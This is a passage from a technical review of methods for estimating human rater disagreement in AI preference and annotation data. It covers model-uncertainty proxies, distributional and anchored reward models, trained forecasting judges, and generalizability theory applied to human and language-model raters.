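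For preferences, a clearer rubric might tell raters whether to reward brevity, but it wouldn't change how many users want a short answer. Zhang and colleagues traced more of MultiPref's disagreement to length than to underspecified prompts. Differences in taste need not make a model uncertain, even when both responses are clear. This may be why disagreement among models identifies ambiguous political texts better than a score gap identifies contested preferences, though the two tests also used different models and measures of uncertainty.

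Results on grading schoolwork are much weaker. In *Towards Transparent AI Grading*, Iyer, Ravikiran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write six short explanations of how it would grade each of 2,750 student answers. They compared the semantic entropy of the explanations with the difference between two human graders' scores.

The correlation between model uncertainty and human disagreement was 0.17, and the AUC for detecting large disagreements was 0.598. The correlation was 0.22 in biology and 0.21 in English, but almost exactly zero in science and English language arts. Having only two graders per answer makes the measure of disagreement noisy, but this was also true in the subjects with higher correlations.

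Iyer and colleagues give examples of mismatches between model uncertainty and human disagreement in both directions. For a reading question about koalas and pandas, the two graders gave the same score, but the model's explanations for it varied widely, with an entropy of 1.33. For an answer about an experiment on plastics, the model's explanations were all the same, with an entropy of zero, but the graders disagreed.

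### Separating a judge's ignorance from disagreement

A single uncertainty score might be a poor proxy for human disagreement because it mixes disagreement with the model's ignorance. Lail tried to separate the two. The method treats a judge's prediction of how people's answers will be distributed as a set of imaginary votes. A small statistical model, fitted to labels already collected, estimates how many imaginary votes each prediction should count as. The method then adds the real votes and divides the entropy of the combined estimate into an aleatoric part, meant to capture disagreement, and an epistemic part, meant to capture ignorance.

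The dice experiment, which used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra as the judge, showed that this can work when the true probabilities are known. The aleatoric part should measure the true spread of the rolls, and its estimate had a correlation of 0.45 with that spread and −0.12 with the error in the estimated probabilities. The epistemic part should measure that error, and its estimate had a correlation of 0.66 with the error and 0.08 with the spread.

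The judge's stated confidence was useless for choosing which dice to focus on, and would have directed attention to many of the wrong ones. It averaged 91 out of 100 for dice with no informative description, 0.4 for dice described only as weighted, and 15 for dice with detailed descriptions, where the predictions were almost perfect.

The results on human judgments were mixed. For each sentence pair in ChaosNLI, the judge predicted what share of people would choose each of three answers. On a scale from 0 to 2, the predicted shares differed from the real ones by 0.458 on average, while two random halves of the human votes differed by only 0.158, so sampling noise explains only part of the error. The judge's stated confidence still averaged 90, and the entropy of its predictions correlated at only 0.11 with the error.

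In Lail's comparison of ways to choose which pairs should receive more votes, choosing by the entropy of the judge's prediction was no better than choosing at random. Choosing by entropy removed 8.2 units of error, and choosing at random removed 8.3.

Estimated ignorance did better, removing 15.0 units, but its advantage is less certain than it looks because this was one of several comparisons outside the main one. Lail's planned main comparison used a related rule that estimates how much error one more vote would remove. That rule removed 12.7 units, and the 95% interval for its advantage over entropy ran from −2.2 to 9.4, which includes zero.

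In this experiment, the fitted model treated each of the judge's forecasts as worth about five human votes. A forecast is therefore a useful addition to an item with three votes but a poor substitute for 50. This estimate applies to direct forecasts of people's answers, once such forecasts have been checked against real votes, but not to the entropy of a judge's verdicts or the gap between two reward scores.

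### What a weak proxy is good for

Even a weak positive correlation between model uncertainty and human disagreement can help in choosing which prompts to send to more raters. Suppose that 24% of items are contested, as in HelpSteer2, and a model identifies them with an AUC of 0.65. If the model's scores for contested and agreed items follow overlapping bell curves of equal width, about 39% of the items in the top fifth of its ranking will be contested, compared with 24% in a random fifth. That top fifth will include about a third of all the contested items.

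Zhang and colleagues used a distributional model in this way on WildBench, a set of real user prompts for testing language models. They averaged the model's predictions over responses from five leading systems and examined the 50 highest-scoring prompts by hand. For 42% of these prompts, some responses complied and others refused, and another 16% of the prompts were underspecified. The method did find prompts worth checking, but the researchers did not report these rates for randomly chosen prompts, so it is unclear how much it improves on random selection.

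When a model's uncertainty determines which items get extra votes, flagging an item on which people agree costs only the money spent on those votes, which will reveal the agreement. It is more serious to miss an item on which people are divided but the model is confident. An uncertainty ranking puts such items near the bottom, so they never receive the votes that would reveal the division. Part of the budget should therefore go to randomly chosen items.

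The choice of signal depends on whether the aim is to find contested items or to estimate disagreement more accurately. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, disagreement among several models identified texts that divided people, so it would be reasonable to try it on unclear prompts. There is no similar evidence for an ordinary reward model's score gap. For more accurate estimates, Lail's results support collecting more votes on the items that have the fewest.

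A random sample also makes it possible to estimate how common disagreement is across a dataset without trusting the proxy on any one item. Nakamura and colleagues use a correction of this kind to measure ambiguity in a collection of texts:

estimated share contested = share flagged in the whole dataset + (share contested in the sample − share flagged in the sample)

Suppose models flag 30% of all items as contested. In a random sample with enough votes to classify each item, people are split on 25% of items, and the models flag 32%. The estimate for the whole dataset is then 30 + (25 − 32), or 23%. This correction removes the flags' bias on average, and the estimate is more precise when the flags match human disagreement more closely. The correction can't be used to identify which items outside the sample are contested.

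Nakamura and colleagues found that recent models agreed with human coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other. They conclude that quality alone gives little reason to prefer careful human coding. Even if they are right about individual labels, a group of models may not have the same spread of opinion as a group of people. In the less clear studies, the models' spread was considerably smaller.

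Comparisons between model judges and people on contested items can also mislead because of how the items are chosen. Researchers often select items because a particular group of raters disagreed about them, which guarantees low agreement within that group but not for a judge from outside it. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) studied claims that model judges outperform people on contested items in software engineering. When they replaced the model judge with a human rater on contested code summaries, the human showed the same apparent advantage.

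Across three benchmarks, the best judges from the original studies agreed less with the panel than a comparable human rater did. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on those judges, so better general ability does not automatically make a model a better substitute for a panel of raters.

Using an untrained proxy to decide how strongly each item influences training would be even riskier, because no later votes would correct its mistakes. Suppose a developer weights each item by 1 minus the entropy, in bits, of the reward model's prediction. If 95% of people prefer one response but the model gives it a probability of 0.50, the item gets a weight of zero, although the model still has something to learn from it. If people are evenly split but the model gives one response a probability of 0.95, the item gets a weight of 0.71.

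## Models trained to predict how people's answers spread

A model's confidence often predicts human disagreement poorly, partly because the model was never trained to predict it. Researchers can instead collect several votes on each of many items and train a model to predict how the votes divide. The model can then forecast the split on items that no rater has seen. This takes more data than using an existing model's confidence, and so far it has worked better for emotions and hate speech than for preferences.

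### Learning from vote shares

Suppose a share q of an item's raters prefer response A, and the model gives A a probability p. With a soft label, the loss is

loss = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The cross-entropy loss on an item's soft label (the share of votes for each answer) equals the average loss over its votes taken separately, so training on either has the same effect. In a two-way vote, the model's predicted probability p for one answer also determines the predicted spread, because two raters should differ with probability 2p(1 − p).

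Label smoothing makes a model less confident without needing extra votes. It takes a fixed fraction of the probability away from the winning answer and shares it equally among all the answers. Kohli compared it with soft-label training on ChaosNLI, using 2,179 training sentence pairs with 100 votes each. The entropy of the model's predictions had a correlation with the entropy of the human votes of 0.64 after soft-label training, 0.49 after training on majority labels, and between 0.45 and 0.49 with five strengths of smoothing.

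Smoothing treats every item alike, so it can't teach a model which items are contested. The strongest smoothing Kohli tried matched the votes slightly better than soft labels on the most contested third of the pairs. On the clearest third, its error was more than twice that of soft labels.

Preferences have proved harder to learn. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* trained DeBERTa, a small language model, on vote shares for 2,000 social media posts about hate speech, 2,000 comments from GoEmotions and 1,250 items from HelpSteer2, each rated by at least four people. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual variance on 1,000 new items per task, next to the best result from much larger models that predicted the votes without this training.

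| Task | DeBERTa, trained on vote shares | Best untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Negative emotion | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Positive emotion | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| HelpSteer2 preferences | 0.02 | 0.23 |

The right-hand column shows only the best of 30 combinations of model and prompt for each task, which makes those results look better than they otherwise would. DeBERTa still did better on every task except preferences. Noise in the votes can't explain that failure, since an untrained model reached 0.23 on the same votes. DeBERTa was also poor at predicting which response most raters preferred, so it had little chance of learning how far they were split. Zhang and colleagues' larger distributional models did better on HelpSteer2, so the problem may be DeBERTa's size or its training set of 1,250 items.

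### A mean and a variance for each response

A soft label describes how people split on an item. It can't show whether one response is divisive in its own right. Some reward models try to capture this by predicting two numbers for each response: the average score that people would give it, μ, and the standard deviation of their scores, σ. These models treat a person's score for each response as a random draw from a bell curve, and assume that the person prefers whichever response scores higher. Then

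P(A preferred) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The denominator is the standard deviation of the difference between two independent scores. (Scores from one person may not be independent, since a generous rater could score both responses highly.)

If the means are 1 and 0 and both standard deviations are 1, the probability is Φ(1/√2), or 0.76. Doubling all four numbers gives Φ(2/√8), which is also 0.76. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number never changes a probability, because the number cancels. Fang and colleagues point out that two-way preference data therefore can't determine the scale, however much is collected. A σ of 2 means nothing on its own, so a developer can't compare it with a σ from another training run.

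Votes on a single item leave even more undetermined. Setting σ_A to √2 and σ_B to 0 also gives 0.76, so the votes don't show which response is divisive. If the two means are equal, the probability is 0.5 whatever the standard deviations are, so two responses that each provoke strong feelings can produce the same votes as two bland ones. Comparing each response with many others would narrow the possibilities, but the overall scale would still be arbitrary.

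### Fixing the scale

Graded answers solve the scale problem because they have their own units. If several raters score a response from 1 to 5, a developer can compute the mean and standard deviation in points. Fang and colleagues show that much coarser grades are enough. Their method uses only whether a response scores above each of two anchors, which are fixed thresholds on the scale of scores.

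Call the thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, and let q₁ and q₂ be the shares of people who would score the response above them. Let z₁ and z₂ be the numbers for which Φ(z₁) = q₁ and Φ(z₂) = q₂. Under the bell-curve assumption, μ − τ₁ = σz₁ and μ − τ₂ = σz₂. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + σz₁

Suppose the threshold for "acceptable" is 0 and the threshold for "excellent" is 1. If 84% of people find a response acceptable and 50% find it excellent, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so μ and σ are both 1. If only 69% find it acceptable but 50% still find it excellent, z₁ falls to 0.5. The mean is still 1, but σ is now 2, so the response divides people more. The calculation assumes that everyone puts the thresholds in the same place. If some raters are stricter than others, those differences will add to σ.

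Most existing preference datasets lack such grades, so Fang and colleagues generated them with the reward model Skywork and two DeepSeek V4 models acting as judges. A response exceeded the lower threshold if its score was above the 25th percentile and the upper threshold if it was above the 75th. They combined these grades with vote shares from four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3, and PersonalLLM. The votes in PersonalLLM come from ten reward models rather than people. The researchers discarded every item whose votes were evenly split, which removed the most contested items.

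They tested the resulting models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. These are the accuracies for models based on the smallest language model they used, Llama 3.2 1B:

| Training data | Bradley–Terry on vote shares | Mean and variance, no anchors | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek V4 Pro anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% |
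| HelpSteer2 | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| PersonalLLM | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% |

Predicting a variance did not reliably help without anchors. The best anchors raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 72.6% to 83.1% on MultiPref and from 87.1% to 88.8% on HelpSteer2. The same models gained only about one point on a second benchmark, PPE-P.

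These gains may come from the anchor grades rather than from better estimates of variance. The grades reflect the judgments of stronger models, including Skywork, which scores 93.1% on RewardBench on its own. None of the competing methods received these grades, so an ordinary Bradley–Terry model might have improved just as much with them.

It is also unclear whether the fitted σ measures human disagreement. Each anchor source gave a response only one grade, so the grades contain no disagreement. When a model can't predict Skywork's or DeepSeek's grade from the text, the anchor part of the training will push σ up, but this increase reflects the model's uncertainty rather than human disagreement. Fang and colleagues recovered the true standard deviations in a simulation, but they drew the simulated anchor grades from the same distribution of scores as the votes. Asking several people whether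 each response is acceptable and whether it is excellent would come closer to matching the simulation.

A mean and a variance also don't show whether raters split into two groups. If half the raters give a response 1 and half give it 5, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2. A bell curve with those values peaks at 3, a score that nobody gave. The diffusion model from Wang and colleagues avoids this problem because it doesn't assume a shape for the distribution of scores. It turns random noise into a score over several steps, guided by a language model's internal representation of the prompt and response. Repeated runs can produce separate clusters of scores, which the researchers looked for in HelpSteer2.

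The scale problem arises again when this model learns from preferences alone. Wang and colleagues trained one version on 569,000 examples with scores for qualities such as helpfulness, and another on 273,000 pairs labeled only with which response won. For the second version, they had to invent target scores, placing every winner one point above the loser. This fixes the scale by assumption and gives a narrow win the same margin as a unanimous one.

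### Asking a judge to forecast the vote

Researchers can also ask a language model directly what share of people would prefer a response. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* tested this on the five tasks in the DeBERTa comparison, using models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. In 95% of matched comparisons, asking for a percentage tracked human variance better than sampling ten verdicts and counting them.

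Reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, had no clear advantage. On HelpSteer2, the average correlation between predicted and actual variance was 0.14 for both reasoning models and ordinary models that answered immediately, and 0.18 for ordinary models told to reason first. Longer reasoning did not reliably help the reasoning models. The researchers read 40 cases in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and its ordinary counterpart gave very different forecasts. In 85% of them, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was based on the assumption that everyone would apply the rating guidelines in the same way. These models date from early 2025 or before, and larger ones tended to do better on HelpSteer2, so current models might give a different result.

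On items where the votes were closely split, the reasoning models' forecasts were nearer to the true shares in only 18% of matched comparisons. But this test favors forecasts near 50%. The minority share on every item was between a third and a half, so a model that always answered 50% would be wrong by at most 17 percentage points. On HelpSteer2, even the best untrained model was wrong by 18 points on average. DeBERTa was wrong by only 11, although its forecasts were almost unrelated to which items people disagreed about.

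Training can improve a judge's forecasts. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained two small language models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to state the probability that a rater would prefer response B. Their most successful method needs only one vote per item. If the judge states p, and y is 1 for a vote for B and 0 for a vote for A, the judge receives a reward of 1 − (p − y)². When a share p* of people prefer B, the average reward is

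1 − (p − p*)² − p*(1 − p*)

The last term doesn't depend on the judge's answer, so the reward is highest when p equals p*.

This training reduced the mean squared error of Gemma's forecasts from 0.107 with the best untrained method to 0.076, and of Qwen's from 0.157 to 0.089. A simpler method, rescaling the untrained models' confidence by a single number, achieved much of that gain, with errors of 0.084 and 0.117. Gemma's error of 0.076 corresponds to a typical miss of about 28 percentage points. The test used ten votes per item, and noise in those votes can account for at most 0.025 of the error.

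The training votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, not from people, so the experiment shows that a judge can learn the spread of another model's answers. Li and colleagues also tested the judges on 1,000 items that three human experts had each labelled. The trained Gemma model agreed with the experts' majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4, but agreement with a majority doesn't show whether a judge can predict a split.

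They also found that one vote on each of 50,000 items worked better than ten votes on each of 5,000, which they attribute to the greater variety of prompts. The two groups of judges also learned by different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

As in the X-ray example, one vote per item also can't show whether a forecast of 0.5 means that raters disagree on each item, or that they agree on each item but in opposite directions across items the model can't tell apart. Instead of collecting one vote on each of 50,000 items, a developer could collect two votes on each of 25,000 items for the same price and train a model to predict whether two raters differ.

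### Training stated confidence on human votes

Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, used people's votes to train two 8-billion-parameter models to label a text, explain the label and state a confidence that matched the share of raters who chose that label. GPT-4o wrote example explanations that mentioned reasons people might disagree. A second training stage used reinforcement learning to reward good explanations and confidence close to the vote share.

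The table shows the average gap between the predicted and actual vote shares for one of the models, Qwen3 8B.

| Task | Training texts | Raters per text | Untrained | Trained on majority labels | Trained with explanations and confidence | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 5,240 | 4–6 | 0.423 | 0.216 | 0.158 | 0.146 |
| Sentiment | 2,075 | 3–5 | 0.235 | 0.246 | 0.156 | 0.147 |
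| Offensiveness | 6,592 | 5 | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.173 | 0.160 |

These gains required about 6,000 to 33,000 human votes per task. Most of the improvement over majority labels came from adding explanations and confidence to the training examples. The rest of the method reduced the error by only about another 0.01.

Lu and colleagues also report correlations of 0.70 to 0.77 between the model's probabilities and the vote shares. These are much higher than the 0.23 for HelpSteer2, but they measure something easier. A model that gives a probability of 0.9 to every text that most people find offensive, and 0.1 to every other text, would have a high correlation without identifying any contested texts.

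### New topics, new people and fresh votes

Noise in the votes used for training affects the predicted spread, and a badly chosen reward can make this worse. Lu and colleagues reward a model for keeping the absolute difference between its stated confidence and the vote share small. Suppose 90% of people would call a certain type of text offensive. Five raters will all call such a text offensive 59% of the time, so a stated confidence of 1.0 earns a higher average reward than the correct answer of 0.9. Penalizing the squared difference removes this bias, but not the noise from careless votes. *SHALA-LLM* (2026), which also uses reinforcement learning to train language models on vote shares, acknowledges that these shares may not capture differences in raters' expertise, background or context.

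Models trained to predict disagreement on one task transfer only weakly to others. When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3 on offensiveness and tested it on sarcasm, the average error was 0.265, compared with 0.423 with no training and 0.146 after training on sarcasm itself. The correlation with the vote shares was 0.35, almost the same as the untrained model's 0.34.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people in the United States, on tasks such as judging politeness and offensiveness. When the input included a code identifying the rater, the model predicted that rater's answers to new texts much better. Its predicted spread of answers also moved closer to the real one on texts that divided people. But for raters who were not in the training data, including their age, gender, race and education barely improved the predictions.

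Demographic traits had seemed to help models predict the answers of raters they had seen in training. Orlikowski and colleagues found that the benefit came mainly from raters whose combination of traits was unique in the data, which let the model identify them individually. A developer whose users differ from the raters therefore can't expect to correct the forecasts just by giving the model the users' demographics.

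The best way to test a predicted spread is to collect new votes from the target population on prompts like those the model will be used on. Two raters per item are enough. Among items where the model predicts a 30% chance that two people will differ, about 30% of the pairs should differ. With 500 such items, the standard error is about two percentage points, and the votes would cost $500 at 50 cents each.

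A model could pass this test by predicting the average rate for every item, so the developer should also check whether it separates contested items from ones raters agree on. One way to check is to score each forecast d as (d − y)², where y is 1 if the two raters differed and 0 if they agreed. If 30% of pairs differ overall, always predicting 0.3 gives an average score of 0.21, and a useful model must score lower. The possible improvement is small. If the true chance of a difference is 10% on half the items and 50% on the rest, even perfect forecasts would score 0.17.

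Kohli ran a limited version of this kind of check by training on the votes of 80 raters per item and testing on new items against the votes of the other 20. Soft labels kept their advantage, which shows that the model had not merely fitted one sample of votes. But all 100 votes came from the same project, so the check did not test how the model would do with a different population.

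## How generalizability theory divides the variance in ratings

Ratings of one item can differ because raters have different general rating habits, because they see that item differently, or because a rater's answers vary from day to day. A model trained to predict the spread of answers learns only the total variance. Generalizability theory estimates how much each cause contributes to the variance across a dataset, which helps a developer decide whether to recruit more raters or ask the same ones again.

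The psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory for educational and psychological tests. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, date the first article on it to 1963, and a 1972 book by Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam gave the first full account. Older test theory treated a score as a true score plus a single error term. Brennan (2003) explains in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* that the newer theory divides that error by source. It uses the arithmetic of analysis of variance without the significance tests.

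An example from Brennan, in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, shows why dividing the error matters. Students write essays on three topics, and two raters mark every essay. The reliability of the students' average marks is 0.74, on a scale where 1 means no error. Doubling the number of topics should raise it to 0.85 if all error is treated as a single term, but only to 0.82 if the error is divided by source. The second figure is lower because adding topics doesn't average out the two raters' differing opinions of the same student.

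### Objects, facets and acceptable conditions

Every analysis starts with an object of measurement, the thing whose scores the researcher wants to tell apart. In Brennan's example it is the student, but in preference data it is usually the item. A facet is a set of similar conditions under which the measurement could take place, such as the possible raters or the possible days of rating.

The researcher also has to state which conditions would be acceptable. Brennan calls these the universe of admissible observations and stresses that the researcher chooses them. One researcher might accept any college instructor with a doctorate in English as a rater, while another wants high school teachers, and results from one group of raters may be of little use to the researcher who wants the other. For preference data, this means choosing the population of raters whose disagreement will be measured.

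A facet is fixed if a repeat of the measurement would use the same conditions. If Brennan's researcher cares only about those three essay topics, the reliability rises from 0.74 to 0.88 without any change in the data, because a student's knack for one of the topics now counts as ability rather than error. The higher figure applies only to essays on those three topics.

In a crossed design every rater judges every item, while in a nested design each item has its own raters. A crossed design lets researchers separate raters' habits from their views of particular items, because each rater's habits show up across all the items. In a nested design, an item might get a high average because people like it or because its raters happened to be generous. The extreme case is a single rater per item, an instance of what *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, teaching slides from the National Council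 on Measurement in Education, calls the "problem of one". Most preference data fall between the two designs, with different but overlapping sets of raters on different items.

### The model for items crossed with raters

Suppose raters compare the two responses in each item on a scale from 1 to 5. A 5 is a strong preference for the response shown first, a 3 is a tie, and a 1 is a strong preference for the response shown second. Every rater judges every item, perhaps more than once. The model for the rating that rater r gives item i on occasion t is

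rating = mean + item + rater + interaction + residual

X_irt = μ + a_i + b_r + c_ir + e_irt

Each effect averages zero, and the effects are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total:

σ²(X) = σ²_item + σ²_rater + σ²_interaction + σ²_residual

These four terms are the variance components. The values in this table are invented for a worked example.

| Component | What it measures | Value |
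|---|---|---|
| Item | How far the items' average ratings differ from one another | 1.0 |
| Rater | How far raters differ in their general habits, such as leaning towards the response shown first | 0.1 |
| Interaction | How far raters' stable views of an item depart from what their habits and the item's average predict | 0.6 |
| Residual | How much one rater's answers to one item vary between occasions, plus anything the model leaves out | 0.5 |

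For example, someone who likes short answers will rate an item with a long first response lower than other people do, and will do so again next week. This stable difference contributes to the interaction between person and item. If the same person misclicks or is in an unusual mood, the effect goes into the residual.

### From mean squares to components

Nobody observes the effects directly, so researchers estimate the components from averages. Three items and three raters are enough to show the method:

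| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item X | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Item Y | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Item Z | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

The items' averages are 4, 3 and 2, which have a variance of 1. Some of that variance comes from chance, because each average is based on only three ratings. To estimate how much, generalizability theory predicts each rating from its item's average and its rater's average. Item X is one point above the overall average of 3, and Rater 3 is one point below it, so the prediction for that pair is 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. The actual rating is 2, which leaves −1 unexplained. Item Y has unexplained parts too, even though its ratings are unanimous, because Rater 1 usually leans towards the first response and Rater 3 towards the second, but both called it a tie.

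The squares of the nine unexplained parts add up to 6. Only four of the nine can vary freely, because the parts must sum to zero in every row and column. Dividing 6 by 4 gives 1.5, which estimates the interaction and the residual together. An average of three ratings contains a third of that variance, or 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from the item averages' observed variance of 1 leaves 0.5 as the estimated item component. The raters' averages are also 4, 3 and 2, so the estimated rater component is 0.5 too.

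The general formulas use mean squares. For n_i items and n_r raters, with one rating for each pair:

MS_item = n_r × variance of the items' averages

MS_rater = n_i × variance of the raters' averages

MS_rest = sum of squared unexplained parts / ((n_i − 1)(n_r − 1))

On average, MS_item equals σ²_interaction + σ²_residual + n_r σ²_item. MS_rater has the same form, with n_i σ²_rater as its last term, and MS_rest equals σ²_interaction + σ²_residual. Solving for the components gives

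σ²_item ≈ (MS_item − MS_rest) / n_r

σ²_rater ≈ (MS_rater − MS_rest) / n_i

σ²_interaction + σ²_residual ≈ MS_rest

In the small table, MS_item is 3 and MS_rest is 1.5, so the item component is again (3 − 1.5)/3 = 0.5. Nine ratings are far too few for a real study. In small samples, the subtraction can produce a negative number, which is impossible for a variance, so researchers often replace it with zero.

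The last formula does not separate the interaction from the residual. With only one rating per pair, we can't tell whether Rater 1 really likes the first response in item Z or pressed the wrong key. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, makes the same point about language models. If a model answers each test question only once, a particular strength on one question can't be distinguished from a lucky guess.

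Repeats separate the two. If every rater judges every item n_t times, the variance among a rater's answers to the same item estimates the residual directly. Call it MS_repeat, and recompute MS_rest from the individual ratings, so that it now equals σ²_residual + n_t σ²_interaction on average. Then

σ²_interaction ≈ (MS_rest − MS_repeat) / n_t

With the worked example's variance components and two ratings per pair, MS_repeat would be about 0.5 and MS_rest about 1.7, which gives an interaction variance of (1.7 − 0.5)/2 = 0.6.

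### Predicting the reliability of another design

A generalizability study, or G study, estimates the variance components. A decision study, or D study, uses those estimates to predict, without new data, how reliable the average ratings would be with a different number of raters or repeats.

Averaging over n_r raters divides the rater and interaction components by n_r. If each rater answers n_t times, averaging also divides the residual by n_r × n_t. Two kinds of error follow:

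relative error = σ²_interaction / n_r + σ²_residual / (n_r n_t)

absolute error = σ²_rater / n_r + relative error

Each has its own coefficient, which is the share of variance in the averages that reflects real differences between items:

relative coefficient = σ²_item / (σ²_item + relative error)

absolute coefficient = σ²_item / (σ²_item + absolute error)

Brennan calls these the generalizability coefficient and the index of dependability. With one rating for each pair, the relative coefficient equals coefficient alpha, a formula from 1951. Cronbach and Shavelson (2004) reassessed alpha in *My Current Thoughts on Coefficient Alpha and Successor Procedures*.

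The relative coefficient suits a developer who wants to rank items by how strongly people prefer the first response. If the same raters judge every item, a shared lean towards that response raises all the averages equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. The absolute coefficient is right for deciding which response wins, because the same lean can push an average from below 3 to above it. In a nested design, each item has different raters, so their habits also affect the ranking, and the relative error equals the absolute error.

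For the worked example with four raters answering once, the relative error is 0.6/4 + 0.5/4 = 0.275, so the relative coefficient is 1/1.275, or 0.78. Raters' habits add 0.1/4 = 0.025 to the error, which lowers the absolute coefficient to 0.77. The same formulas cover other designs:

| Design | Ratings per item | Relative coefficient | Absolute coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, once | 1 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
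| Two raters, twice each | 4 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Four raters, once each | 4 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Four raters, twice each | 8 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Eight raters, once each | 8 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

For the same number of ratings, new raters improve the average more than repeats do, because new raters help average out both the interaction and the residual, while repeats reduce only the residual. Even if the four raters answered each item an unlimited number of times, the relative coefficient would only reach 0.87, slightly below what eight raters achieve with one answer each. But a developer needs repeats to find out how much of the disagreement is lasting. A sensible plan is to spend most of the budget on new raters and have some of them judge a subset of items twice.

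### Item variance is not disagreement

The item component measures how far apart the items' average ratings are, not how much raters disagree about each item. If all raters give a 5 to half the items and a 1 to the other half, the item component is large even though the raters agree completely. If instead half the raters give every item a 5 and the other half give every item a 1, every item averages 3, so the item component is zero despite the greatest disagreement the scale allows.

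Disagreement on a typical item is the sum of the other three components. In the worked example it is 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.2, which is the expected variance when different raters each rate the same item once. For votes coded 0 and 1, this sum is half the average chance that two raters differ. Raters' habits and the interaction make up 0.7 of the 1.2, so about 58% of the disagreement would persist if the same people answered again.

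A high coefficient doesn't mean that people agree. Moving from four raters to eight makes the average more precise, which raises the relative coefficient from 0.78 to 0.88, but the disagreement on a typical item stays at 1.2. The theory's standard coefficients count the interaction as error because they describe how well an average ranks items. A developer who wants to know how many users an average would disappoint can learn much of the answer from the interaction.

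Each component is also an average over the whole dataset. An interaction component of 0.6 could come from small differences on every item or large ones on a few, so finding the contested items requires a separate estimate for each item.

### The same analysis on model raters

Researchers have begun to run G studies on language models that act as judges. The models replace raters, and repeated runs replace occasions. The wording of the instructions can be another facet.

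*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compares human and model ratings of the same 120 essays. Thirty university students of Chinese each wrote two stories and two emails, and two trained exam raters and seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave each essay an overall score from 0 to 6. The student was the object of measurement. The table omits the two components that don't involve raters, and its last row is the sum of the four that do.

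| Component | People, stories | Models, stories | People, emails | Models, emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.286 | 0.345 | 0.504 | 0.345 |
| Rater (general severity) | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.096 | 0.000 |
| Student by rater | 0.059 | 0.094 | 0.054 | 0.021 |
| Task by rater | 0.000 | 0.070 | 0.004 | 0.188 |
| Student by task by rater, with residual | 0.068 | 0.311 | 0.088 | 0.396 |
| Spread of scores on one essay | 0.218 | 0.511 | 0.242 | 0.605 |

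The models differed less than the people in general severity but much more in how they scored particular essays. With two tasks of each type and two raters, the relative coefficient was 0.81 for people and 0.71 for models. There were no repeated ratings, so the large last component for the models could reflect stable differences in how they score particular essays or randomness from one run to the next. The human severity component is also uncertain, since it comes from comparing just two people.

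The models' scores for a single essay had more than twice the variance of the human scores. On the less clear political texts that Nakamura and colleagues studied, models disagreed less than people did. A developer therefore can't multiply model disagreement by a fixed factor to get human disagreement.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, included the repeats that the essay comparison lacked. Twelve models each scored 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Differences between essays on the same topic accounted for 56.7% of the variance, differences in the models' general severity for 16.7%, the interaction between model and essay for 14.3%, and differences between repeated runs for 7.8%. These components imply a relative coefficient of 0.72 for ranking essays on one topic with a single score from one model. As in the worked example, adding judges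 helps more than repeating runs. Three runs of the same model would raise the coefficient to 0.77, and one run each of three models would raise it to 0.88.

The models' average scores ranged from 30 points above the human scores to 189 points below them. Every model's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56, so correlation barely reflected these differences in severity. On a second set of essays, in English, the standard deviation of the models' average scores was 8 to 15 times that implied by the gap between two trained raters. The Chinese essays showed the opposite pattern, perhaps because the sample answers that Song and colleagues gave their models for several score levels brought the models' standards closer together.

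Much of the variance between a model's runs comes from its temperature setting. For the 11 models that Sunkavalli tested at a temperature of zero, the setting accounted for between 38% and 100% of this variance. Repeated runs made the models' scores more stable but did not make them accurate. On three of the four sets of English essays, even the best model was further from the human scores than one trained rater was from another.

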